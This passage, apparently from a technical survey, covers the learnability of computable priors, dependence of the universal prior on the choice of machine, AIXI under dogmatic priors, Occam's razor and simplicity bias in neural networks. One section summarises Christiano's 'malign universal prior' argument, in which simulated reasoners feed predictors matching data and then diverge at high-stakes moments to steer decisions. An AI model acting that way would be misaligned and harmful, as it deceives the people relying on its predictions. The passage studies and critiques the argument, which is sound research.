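One program of this kind, described by Karlis Podnieks in 1975, has an error rate that tends to 0 on every computable sequence. After n stones, it runs the first log₂ n programs on a fixed list in parallel until one of them reproduces all n stones and outputs the next one, which it gives as its prediction. A program that leads to a wrong prediction no longer fits the data and drops out, so there are at most 20 wrong predictions in the first million stones. Podnieks's program can fail to answer much more often. If program number 20 on the list generates the stones, it is only certain to answer after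 about a million stones, and if program number 100 does, after about 10³⁰.

This result is compatible with Putnam's argument because the program can stay silent. Constructing a sequence that always contradicts it would mean waiting for answers it might never give. Even so, if silence counts as a mistake, no program makes only finitely many mistakes on every computable sequence. If one did, then any sequence of stones would have some continuation on which it answers. A second program could repeatedly search for such a continuation and add the opposite of the answer, producing a computable sequence on which the first program is wrong infinitely often. A program that always answers does much worse, because it is wrong every time on some computable sequence.

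For Bayesians, the result depends on what counts as learning. Suppose learning requires that the probability assigned to the stone that actually comes next tend to 1. Belot proves that, under this definition, some computable prior can learn a set of sequences if and only if some program that always gives an answer can learn it.

If it's enough for that stone to have a probability above 1/2, a computable prior can copy any program, including Podnieks's. The copy starts with the probability of green at 1/2 and runs the program. If the program answers "green" after k steps, the probability becomes 1/2 + 1/10ᵏ⁺¹, and if it answers "blue", 1/2 − 1/10ᵏ⁺¹. If it never answers, the probability stays at 1/2. We can compute the probability to any number of decimal places without knowing whether the program will ever answer, because later answers affect only later decimal places.

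An answer after five steps gives a probability of 0.500001. Under log loss, such a prior is hardly better than a coin flip, since it loses almost a full bit per stone even when it is always right. Belot shows that this can't be improved much. If a computable prior's predictions eventually stay more than a fixed distance from 1/2 on every sequence in some set, the prior can learn no more than a program that always gives an answer could. To learn more, it has to keep making predictions close to 1/2.

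Someone who knows that her data are computable faces a further problem. Consider sequences in which the number of blue stones before the first green one is the list number of a program that generates the whole sequence. A simple program can learn all of these. It predicts blue until the first green stone, counts the blue ones, and then runs the program with that number. A computable prior can copy this program, but Belot proves that no computable prior that does so gives probability 1 to the data being computable. She therefore has to leave that knowledge out of her prior or accept a prior that learns less.

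### Priors over statements of arithmetic

Putnam also wanted an inductive logic to cover a language rich enough for empirical science, which would have to include arithmetic. The statement that the stones at prime-numbered positions are green, for example, uses multiplication. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study priors that give a probability to every sentence of such a language. They start from the standard assumptions, which Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir set out in 1982:

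- Every truth of arithmetic has probability 1.
- If two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.
- The probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers up to n has it.

No prior that satisfies these assumptions is arithmetically definable, meaning that no formula of arithmetic specifies its values. This is much stronger than incomputability, because every limit-computable function is definable, as is everything a computer could calculate with any of the boxes described above. The proof uses Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If the prior were definable, "has probability 1" could be written as such a formula.

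Giving probability 1 only to what the usual axioms of arithmetic can prove does not help as long as the third assumption remains. A perfect number is one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. A finite calculation shows whether any given odd number is perfect, so the probability that the first n numbers include an odd perfect number is always 0 or 1. The limit as n grows is therefore 1 if an odd perfect number exists and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not anyone has a proof. Mercier and colleagues show that the third assumption also follows from the other two if the language is only about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

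They therefore drop it and replace truth with provability in the other two, which makes limit-computable priors possible. One way to construct such a prior is to go through all sentences in order and accept each one unless the sentences accepted so far refute it. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. Evidence can't change a prior built this way in any interesting way, but a mixture of several, each with a different starting assumption about the stones, does respond to evidence.

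These priors are still not computable, or even semi-computable. If one were computable, a program could go through the sentences and, for each one, keep either the sentence or its negation, choosing one that has positive probability together with everything kept so far. The kept sentences would form a consistent set that includes the axioms and settles every question of arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a set.

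Mercier and colleagues don't think limit-computability is good enough. It doesn't guarantee how fast the error shrinks. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually know this rate. The impossibility result applies only to priors that give probability 1 to every theorem, and no program can tell all theorems from non-theorems. Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for priors that reflect only conclusions drawn from what has already been learned, such as B from A and "if A then B". A program that predicts the colours of stones doesn't need a probability for every sentence of arithmetic.

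### Approximations with a time limit

Solomonoff described his theory in 1997 as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for practical systems. The usual way to approximate the universal prior is to consider only programs up to a certain length and stop each one after a certain number of steps. As both limits rise, the values approach those of the universal prior.

If the limits are fixed, the predictor gives probability 0 to nearly all long sequences. For example, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 2,000 stones but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits. After a sequence with probability 0, the predictor can't predict the next stone. A designer can avoid this by letting the limits grow with the data or by adding a model to the mixture that treats each stone as a coin flip. But the predictor is still computable, so there is still a computable sequence that it never learns.

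A good approximation can still learn a great deal. For example, a computable mixture can cover every sequence for which some program produces the nth stone within n² steps. Putnam's construction then yields a sequence that must take longer than that to compute. Belot cites a theorem of Lenore and Manuel Blum which implies that every program that always gives an answer is limited in this way. In a suitable sense, such a program can learn a set of sequences exactly when some computable time limit covers the whole set. Raising the limit adds more sequences, but no computable limit covers all the computable ones.

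Calling a predictor an approximation to the universal prior gives little information about which patterns it covers. Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as such an approximation for some choice of universal machine and limits. He thinks the advice to approximate the universal prior is little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

Approximations also need not agree with each other in the long run. Let A be a computable approximation and D the sequence that Putnam's construction yields for it. Let B be a mixture that gives D a weight of 1/1,000 and A's prior the rest. If the stones follow D, A's prior gives the first n of them a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, so B's posterior probability for D is at least

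1 / (1 + 999/2ⁿ).

This is about 0.51 after 10 stones and 0.999 after 20. From then on, B gives each stone a probability of at least 0.999, while A never gives any of them more than 1/2, so they never come to agree even though they see the same stones. By contrast, any two universal priors come to agree, with probability 1, on data from a computable source.

Sterkenburg reports that Neth used this difference in 2023 to pose a dilemma for defenders of the universal prior. They say that its incomputability doesn't matter because computers can approximate it, and that the choice of universal prior doesn't matter because all universal priors agree in the long run. But the approximations don't have to agree, so defenders can't use both replies together. A defender could accept only approximations that give probability 0 to the same sequences, but these would all miss some of the same computable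 patterns, and she would need a reason for ruling out those patterns in particular.

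## How much depends on the choice of universal machine?

One side of Neth's dilemma was the claim that all universal priors agree in the long run. A related result, the invariance theorem, limits how far two universal machines can differ. For any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that, for every sequence x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on U. The proof is short. Because U is universal, some fixed string of bits, called a compiler, makes it imitate V. Putting this compiler in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the compiler's length. The same holds in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer compiler. A similar argument shows that the total log losses of the two universal priors never differ by more than a fixed number of bits.

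Suppose this number is 1,000. Over a million stones, the difference is at most 0.001 bits per stone. Over 100 stones, the theorem allows a difference of up to 10 bits per stone. That limit isn't useful, because someone who always predicts 1/2 loses only one bit per stone.

Sterkenburg points out that the effect of the choice depends on whether we fix the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and consider longer and longer sequences, a sequence's complexities on the two machines, divided by its length, converge. But for any given sequence, we can choose two machines that make the difference between its complexities as large as we like.

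### The same stones on different machines

Suppose we toss a fair coin 100 times and record the results as green and blue stones. On an ordinary machine U, the shortest program for this sequence is very probably at least 90 bits long. We can build another machine, V, that first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, V prints those 100 stones, and if it is 1, V runs U on the bits that follow. V is universal, and on V the irregular sequence has a complexity of one bit. The complexity of every other sequence is at most one bit higher on V than on U.

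A designer can just as easily make a simple sequence complex. A machine W could print nothing unless its input starts with 1,000 zeros, and then run U on the rest. On W, even 100 green stones have a complexity above 1,000 bits. This doesn't change any predictions after the first stone, because W divides the probability of every sequence by the same number. To change those predictions, a designer has to move probability from some sequences to others.

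She can do this almost at will because every universal mixture is the universal prior of some machine, as Wood and colleagues proved. Let M be an ordinary universal prior that gives every run of green stones a probability of at least 1/1,024, and consider two mixtures that contain it.

The first gives M a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and gives the rest to a fair coin. After 500 green stones, the probability that the next is green is still 1/2 to about 150 decimal places. M begins to outweigh the coin only after roughly 1,000 green stones. By the 1,030th, the odds against the coin are at least a million to one, and the predictions are practically those of M. So this universal prior behaves like the uniform prior for the first thousand stones.

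The second mixture gives M a weight of 0.01 and the hypothesis "100 green stones, then blue for ever" a weight of 0.99. After 100 green stones, it gives blue a probability of at least 99%. If the next stone is green, that hypothesis is ruled out and the mixture's later predictions match M's. The mixture's total log loss is at most 6.7 bits higher than M's, but a designer could add hypotheses that predict a switch to blue after 101 stones, 102 stones and so on.

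### Is this Carnap's problem again?

The universal prior's early predictions depend on the choice of programming language, much as Carnap's depended on the choice of predicates. In a language where "grue" is a basic command, "all emeralds are grue" is a shorter program than "all emeralds are green".

The universal prior still does better in the long run. It learns patterns that Laplace's rule misses, such as alternating colours, and a bad choice of machine adds only a fixed amount to the total loss.

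In the short run the universal prior is worse than Carnap's continuum, because it leaves far more choices open. Once Carnap had fixed his predicates and treated them symmetrically, he had only λ left to choose. No value of λ makes blue more probable than green after 100 green stones. A universal prior can give blue almost any probability at that point, and nothing in the theory counts against such a prior.

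### The search for a natural machine

An obvious remedy is to find one machine that deserves to be the standard. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an attempt by the physicist Markus Müller, published in 2010. Müller considered the probability that one universal machine imitates another, which is higher when the compiler is shorter. These probabilities define a random walk from machine to machine. Müller proved that the walk has no stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities for the machines that further steps leave unchanged. Such a distribution could have provided weights that favour no machine arbitrarily.

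Another idea is to accept only machines that have short compilers to and from some reference machine. This would exclude W. But Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the reference machine.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that we can't choose a machine just by checking which one has led to good predictions in the past. Learning which bias suits the world is itself a learning problem, so it needs a bias of its own. They illustrate this with a simplified model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed rule that assigns one of 19 answers to each of 19 inputs, and each day the creatures that give the wrong answer to that day's input die. After three days, every survivor has the right answers to three inputs. If the original population contained all possible rules in equal numbers, only 1 in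 19 of the survivors will get a fourth input right. The survivors do better than chance on new inputs only if the original population was already biased towards suitable rules.

### Complexity relative to what one already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to an observer instead of looking for an absolute measure. Their machine has a second input tape, q, which holds all the information the observer already has. They call the machine together with this tape her "information vantage point". A sequence is simple if a short program can produce it using q. For someone with a copy of *Hamlet* on her disk, the text of the play has a very short description, because a program only needs to specify where to find it.

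The relative universal prior M^q(x) is the probability that the machine prints x when its program consists of random bits and it can consult q. Let p be the complete code of some rival predictor, including any data stored in it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, on every sequence x,

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ log [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)] + a constant.

M^(p,q) is the prior of an observer who has p as well as q. The logarithm therefore measures how much the rival's code would help an observer who already has q predict x. Suppose x records who wins 100 evenly matched games next year. A rival with the results stored in its code loses nothing, while M^q might lose 100 bits, and the logarithm is also about 100 bits. If the rival's code instead contains a million random bits unrelated to the games, the logarithm is close to 0. The older kind of bound, which uses the length of the rival's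 code, would allow a difference of a million bits. A second theorem implies that no short program can create the missing information about x, even if it uses random numbers.

On this account, the choice of language loses its importance because q already contains every language the observer knows. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) considers language dependence the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory and calls the proposal a possible solution.

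This is at best a partial solution, because the constant in the bound still depends on the machine that reads q. If the constant is 1,000 bits, the theorem gives no useful guarantee about the first 100 stones. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that one can choose a machine that makes the constants small, but the proposal was meant to make that choice unimportant. They also concede that M^q may predict badly, and claim only that nobody with the same information could do much better.

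### When the learner chooses what it sees

A predictor sees the next observation whatever it predicted, so it eventually sees evidence against a bad universal prior, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to agents in 2000 with AIXI, an idealised and incomputable agent. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has a universal prior over computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to rewards in the distant future.

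Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no counterpart of the invariance theorem. For any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow it. Imagine an agent that chooses each day between two mines. The north mine pays a reward of 0.2 a day. The south mine pays 0.9, but the agent has never tried it. The policy is "always dig in the north mine", and the prior has two parts:

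- an ordinary universal mixture, with a weight of 0.005;
- a trap, with a weight of 0.5, which behaves exactly like that mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 for ever after the first departure from it.

(The weights of a universal mixture may sum to less than 1.) The trap therefore starts out 100 times as probable as the ordinary mixture. Both assign the same probability to everything that can happen in the north mine, so the odds are still 100 to 1 after a million days there. Going south has an expected value of at most 1/101, or about 0.01, even if the ordinary mixture predicts the highest possible reward. Staying is worth 0.2, so the agent never goes south and never learns that the trap doesn't exist. It would leave only if the expected value of staying fell to about 0.01.

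The agent's predictions meanwhile become very accurate. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. It may learn everything about the north mine without learning anything about the south one.

The same construction can make AIXI fail at predicting a sequence of bits, where each correct prediction earns a reward of 1. If the prior favours a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing. An agent that maximises only the next reward avoids this failure, because a threat about later rewards can't affect its choices.

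Requiring compilers to be short would not exclude these priors. In the mine example, the compiler from the bad machine to the ordinary one needs only about 7 bits. The compiler in the other direction has to describe the policy, so it is also short if the policy is simple.

Leike and Hutter describe another way an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps can fail. Their "indifference prior" comes from a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits before passing them to the environment. Every action then has the same expected value, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any policy. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from acting at all.

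These results also affect a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It defines an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior, its score on a measure that uses a different prior can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. And for any computable policy, even "do nothing", some universal prior gives that policy almost the highest possible score.

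The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. In the mine example, about one draw in a hundred would come from the ordinary mixture, and the agent would go south under some of those hypotheses. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent also adds exploration. In any computable environment, its average shortfall from the best value still attainable tends to 0, whichever universal machine it uses.

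That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that falls into a real trap still satisfies it by attaining the best value possible from inside the trap, which is tiny. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration is much safer where the agent can recover from every mistake. Hutter had shown that in one class of such environments, a Bayesian agent with an ever-longer planning horizon learns to act optimally without any extra exploration.

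### Reasoners inside short programs

In the examples so far, the trouble came from a strange machine. The researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior may be "malign" on natural machines too, and Mark Xu set out the argument again in 2020. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, since the universal prior sets no limit on running time.
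2. Intelligent beings develop in some of these universes.
3. Some of the beings work out that people elsewhere use a universal prior to make decisions, and want to influence those decisions.
4. They know that a short program can simulate their universe and read off what is written in some easily described place. There they write a sequence that matches the data of the people they want to influence, up to an important moment, and then continues in whatever way suits their own aims.
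5. The program that reads this sequence is about as short as the program for the true source of the data, or shorter.

The fifth premise is the least obvious. To predict what a certain camera will record, the honest program must contain the laws of our universe and specify that camera among all the places where it could read data. The beings can save some of those bits by imitating only data on which important decisions depend. If their program is 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it starts with about 1,000 times the honest program's weight. Both programs predict the same data until the important moment, so no observation before then changes this ratio. This resembles the hypothesis "100 green stones, then blue for ever", but here nobody chose a peculiar machine.

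A first reply is that Solomonoff's theorem still holds. Once the beings' sequence departs from the data, the data rule out their program, and the total loss from all such programs stays within the usual bound. This is enough for someone who cares about average performance. But these errors would come when they do the most harm, and the bound doesn't prevent that.

The premises about the beings are also open to question. Predicting someone else's data in detail might take more resources than the influence is worth to them. Different groups might want different outcomes, and then the effects of their programs would partly cancel out. Nobody can settle the fifth premise by calculation, because the universal prior is incomputable and a difference of a few bits, which also depends on the choice of machine, would reverse the conclusion.

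Finally, the argument depends on programs with enormous running times. A predictor that gives less weight to slow programs would largely exclude simulated universes, which protects practical systems from the argument in its original form. Such a predictor could still include smaller programs that reason about how their predictions will be used, if those programs run fast enough.

### Does the universal prior justify Occam's razor?

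Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the universal prior respects both this principle and Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits. It gives every program some weight, but halves that weight for each extra bit of length. Since a learner that uses the universal prior also learns every computable pattern, it seems to follow that preferring simplicity leads to the truth.

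Sterkenburg denies that this follows. The proof that the universal prior is reliable uses domination, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. The proof does not use simplicity. The second mixture above, which began with 99% of its weight on a switch from green to blue, is reliable for exactly the same sources as M.

Sterkenburg also shows that the link with short programs depends on one way of writing the prior. The usual definition feeds fair coin flips to a universal machine, so every four-bit program has probability 1/16. Suppose instead the coin lands on 0 three times out of four. The program 0000 then has probability 81/256 and the program 1111 has 1/256, although they are equally long. He proved that biased flips, fed to suitable universal machines, produce exactly the same class of universal priors as fair ones.

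A weak form of the razor does survive. Infinitely many positive weights can sum to 1 only if all but finitely many are tiny, so sufficiently long programs must get very little weight. But this is true of any prior over an infinite list, in any order, and it gives no reason to prefer one particular hypothesis to another.

Ebtekar and colleagues concede that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can give short codes to the sequences that the prior makes probable. They therefore prefer hypotheses that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them from what the observer already knows.

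Computer scientists have another argument for the razor, which doesn't use the universal prior. Suppose we fix N hypotheses before seeing any data, then draw m examples at random. The probability that some hypothesis with an error rate above ε fits all the examples is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. There are 1,024 descriptions of exactly ten bits, so with 100 examples and an error rate of 10% the bound is 1,024 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7%. For descriptions of 20 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. A short hypothesis that fits the data therefore seems more trustworthy than a long one.

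The philosopher Daniel Herrmann objected in 2020 that the bound depends only on the number of hypotheses. Any 1,024 hypotheses get the same guarantee, including 1,024 very complicated ones, so a similar theorem would support a preference for complexity.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example of the same difficulty. An unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function x fits these data and belongs to a class of 361 straight lines. The function x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits them, and belongs to a class of 361 cubics that all begin with x³ − 4x². At the next input, 0, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 9. The bound is the same whichever class someone fixes in advance. As with empirical risk minimisation, the guarantee doesn't show that the class suits the problem.

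Zohar Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis published a response to Herrmann in 2025. Louis is among the researchers who have compared the simplicity bias of neural networks with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much, and wonders whether it might be what Keinath-Esmail and Louis themselves call "decorative prose".

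## What prior does a neural network have before training?

A network's starting parameters determine its output for every input, so drawing them at random also draws a function at random. The network's prior over functions is the probability P(f) of drawing each function f. Researchers estimate P(f) by drawing the parameters many times and counting how often the network computes each function.

The simplest network is the perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and that both weights come from a bell curve centred on 0:

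- With probability 1/4 both weights are positive, and the perceptron outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0. This function is "or".
- With probability 1/4 both weights are negative, and the output is always 0.
- With probability 1/2 the weights have opposite signs. There are then four possible functions, each with probability 1/8, depending on which weight is negative and which is larger.

"Or" is therefore twice as probable as "copy the first input", which is one of these four. The other ten functions of two inputs have probability 0, because no weights produce them.

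Many parameter settings give the same function. Any two positive weights compute "or", and in a larger network, swapping two units in the same layer along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. Some functions have fewer settings than others because their parameters must meet more conditions. "Or" only requires both weights to be positive, while "copy the first input" requires a positive first weight and a negative second weight with a smaller absolute value.

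### Seven inputs

A Boolean function is a function whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible settings, so a Boolean function of seven inputs can be written as a list of 128 outputs, one for each setting. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the uniform prior gives each of them probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the prior of a small network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, which replace negative values with zero. They checked that the network could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and sampled its parameters up to ten billion times.

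If all functions were equally probable, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The network produced some functions over and over. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the results closely followed the curve

P(function of rank r) = 1 / (ln(2¹²⁸) × r) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r).

The most common function on this curve has a probability of about 1.1%, which is 4 × 10³⁶ times its probability under the uniform prior. Drawing the parameters from different distributions hardly changed the curve's shape.

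The estimated probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated. Ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below one in ten billion, and a function that appears once may be far rarer than that. If the curve is right, the ten billion most probable functions together have only about a quarter of the total probability. Most draws would then produce a function that appears nowhere else in the sample.

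The common functions were simple. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which splits a sequence into "words" and starts a new word when the sequence stops repeating earlier material. For 128 outputs, the complexity is 7 times the number of words, averaged over reading the list forwards and backwards, or just 7 if all the outputs are the same. An alternating list has three words (1, then 0, then everything else, which is a repetition), so its complexity is 21. An irregular list has many more. Every function with a high probability had a low complexity K, and the probabilities stayed below a ceiling of the form

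P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling.

This measure has known weaknesses. It treats the digits of π as complex, although a short program can print them, and it depends on the order of the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues used numerical order and argued that the choice has a negligible effect as long as the order is simple. They also found that a function's probability correlated with other measures of complexity, including the size of the shortest logical formula for the function.

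### Why probable functions should be simple

The ceiling came from an argument in Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. The argument applies to any procedure that turns random inputs into outputs. For a neural network, the random inputs are the parameters and the outputs are the functions.

1. Write a program that goes through all the parameter settings, works out the function for each, and tallies the probability of every function. Parameters have finitely many digits in a computer, so this is possible in principle. The program can be short even though the tally is enormous.
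2. Use the tally to give each function a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. A standard method gives f a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(f) bits, so a function with probability 1/1,024 gets about 11 bits.
3. The program and the codeword together identify f. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most 1 − log₂ P(f) + c, where c is roughly the length of the program.

Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + 1 + c). A probable function has a short codeword, so it must be simple.

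The argument works only if the procedure itself is simple, because otherwise c is too large for the bound to be useful. Dingle and colleagues illustrated this with two procedures, each based on a 32-by-32 matrix. In both, over half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs. The procedure with a simple matrix favoured simple outputs, while the one with a random matrix favoured some outputs regardless of their complexity.

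For networks with seven inputs, the theorem alone gives little support for the ceiling. A typical function takes 128 bits to write down, and a program that builds and runs a network could easily be longer. Nobody has proved that a compression measure can replace K(f), either. The evidence for the ceiling in small networks is therefore that it fits the measurements. It also fits measurements of RNA folding and of a model of financial trading. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers have not yet determined which systems will behave this way.

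A simple function can also have a probability far below the upper bound. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) connects such cases with random inputs that are unusually simple. More importantly, the bound doesn't show that a network favours any functions at all, because a network that produced all 2¹²⁸ functions equally often would also satisfy it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) acknowledges that the argument shows only that if there is a bias, it has this form.

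### A proof for the perceptron

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that a bias exists in a very simple case, a perceptron with n inputs whose weights are as likely to be negative as positive. Let t be the number of input settings for which the perceptron outputs 1. Every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ.

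The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. Suppose the sizes are 3 and 2. The subsets of these weights, including the empty one, have total sizes of 0, 2, 3 and 5, and t is the number of these totals that exceed the combined size of the negative weights. If only the 2 is negative, the totals 3 and 5 exceed it, so t is 2. The perceptron outputs 1 in two cases, when only the first input is on, which gives a sum of 3, and when both inputs are on, which gives 3 − 2 = 1.

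Each input setting picks out a collection of weights, made up of the positive weights it switches on and the negative weights it leaves off. The perceptron's sum is the total size of this collection minus the total size of all the negative weights. Every possible collection comes from exactly one input setting. The 2ⁿ equally probable choices of signs therefore always produce each value of t exactly once.

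This resembles the first step in Carnap's measure m*, which gives equal probability to each number of green stones. With seven inputs, each value of t, the number of input settings for which the function outputs 1, has probability 1/128. Only "always 0" has t = 0, so it gets the full 1/128. A perceptron can compute only seven functions that output 1 for a single setting, so they have an average probability of 1/896 each. Many more functions output 1 for about half of the settings, so each value of t in that range has its 1/128 divided among many more functions. The uniform prior over all functions gives a probability of about 7% to t = 64 and 3 × 10⁻³⁹ to t = 0.

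Mingard and colleagues call this a bias towards low entropy, meaning functions that give mostly the same output. These functions are also simple in the sense that a short formula can list their few exceptions. But entropy doesn't fully explain which functions are probable. "Copy one input" outputs 1 for exactly half of the settings, so it has the highest possible entropy, but is still one of the more probable functions with t = 64. The probabilities of functions with the same t also depend on the distribution of the weights.

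A perceptron can compute only a small fraction of all Boolean functions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to larger networks. But Mingard and colleagues also proved that, for very wide networks, each additional ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards low entropy.

### Infinitely wide networks

Very wide networks are easier to analyse because their prior has an exact formula. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process as a hidden layer gets wider. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that this work on random networks predates current research on simplicity bias.

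The output is a sum of contributions from many hidden units with independent random parameters. If no single unit contributes much, the central limit theorem implies that this sum follows a bell curve. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also have a joint bell-curve distribution, and a prior over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process. When the average output is 0, the distribution depends only on the covariances, which measure how strongly the outputs at each pair of inputs vary together.

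For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no threshold terms (constants added to each unit's sum), the correlation between the outputs at two inputs depends only on the angle θ between them, in radians:

ρ = [sin θ + (π − θ) × cos θ] / π

For further layers, one sets cos θ to the correlation just found and applies the formula again. If the network outputs 1 when its sum is positive, two inputs get the same label with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π:

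| Angle between the inputs | Same label, one hidden layer | Same label, three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 84% | 86% |
| 90° | 60% | 71% |
| 180° | 50% | 66% |

Under the uniform prior, any two different inputs have a 50% chance of getting the same label. Under the one-layer network's prior, if one input is labelled 1, the probability that an input 30° away is also labelled 1 rises from 50% to 84%. This prior is therefore responsive, and the angle between two inputs determines how much the label of one changes the probability of the other's. The table also shows that adding ReLU layers raises the agreement even between inputs that point in opposite directions, which makes functions that give mostly the same output more likely.

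Real networks have finite width, so Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the approximation on ten images of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 784 units labelled each image 0 or 1, which allows 1,024 combinations of labels. They drew ten million sets of parameters and counted how often each combination occurred. These frequencies matched those under the Gaussian process very closely. The researchers then used the approximation on 1,000 photographs, for which direct counting is impossible, and again found that the more probable labellings were simpler.

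### How the design changes the prior

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) says that a strong skew towards simple functions has repeatedly been found in common network designs. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) showed that this skew isn't a property of neural networks in general. They evaluated networks with two inputs and random parameters on a grid of points. Each network's outputs form a greyscale image of its function, which is smooth if the function is simple and noisy if it is complex. They measured complexity by the frequencies of the waves that make up the image, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by how well it compresses. The three measures correlated closely.

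| Lower complexity | No effect | Higher complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar operations | Number of units in a layer | Other operations, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the threshold terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | More layers |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying units' values together |

Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. Doubling a ReLU unit's inputs doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the function without adding detail. Tanh, by contrast, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Large weights turn it into a sharp step, and stacking many steps produces a complicated function.

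Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the values in a layer to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the size of the weights no longer matters. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the input can bypass the operations that would complicate it.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its parameters were the strengths of waves of every frequency. With random parameters, it produced functions that looked like white noise. They could train it with gradient descent but found it practically useless.

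A network can also favour individual simple functions and still usually compute a complex one. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the weights of a ten-layer tanh network with seven inputs. With large weights, in what physicists call the chaotic regime, they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average function has a probability of only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest ones would still appear only about once in 30 trillion draws.

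The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this pattern in the network with small weights. If each function's probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), the total probability of each level grows as 2^(K/2), and almost every function drawn is complex.

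### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, take a sequence of symbols as input and use attention to combine information from different positions. For sequences of 0s and 1s, a convenient measure of a function's complexity is its sensitivity, the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random sequence changes the output. Sensitivity ranges from 0 for a constant function to 1 for parity, which reports whether the number of 1s is even. A function drawn from the uniform prior has a sensitivity close to 1/2.

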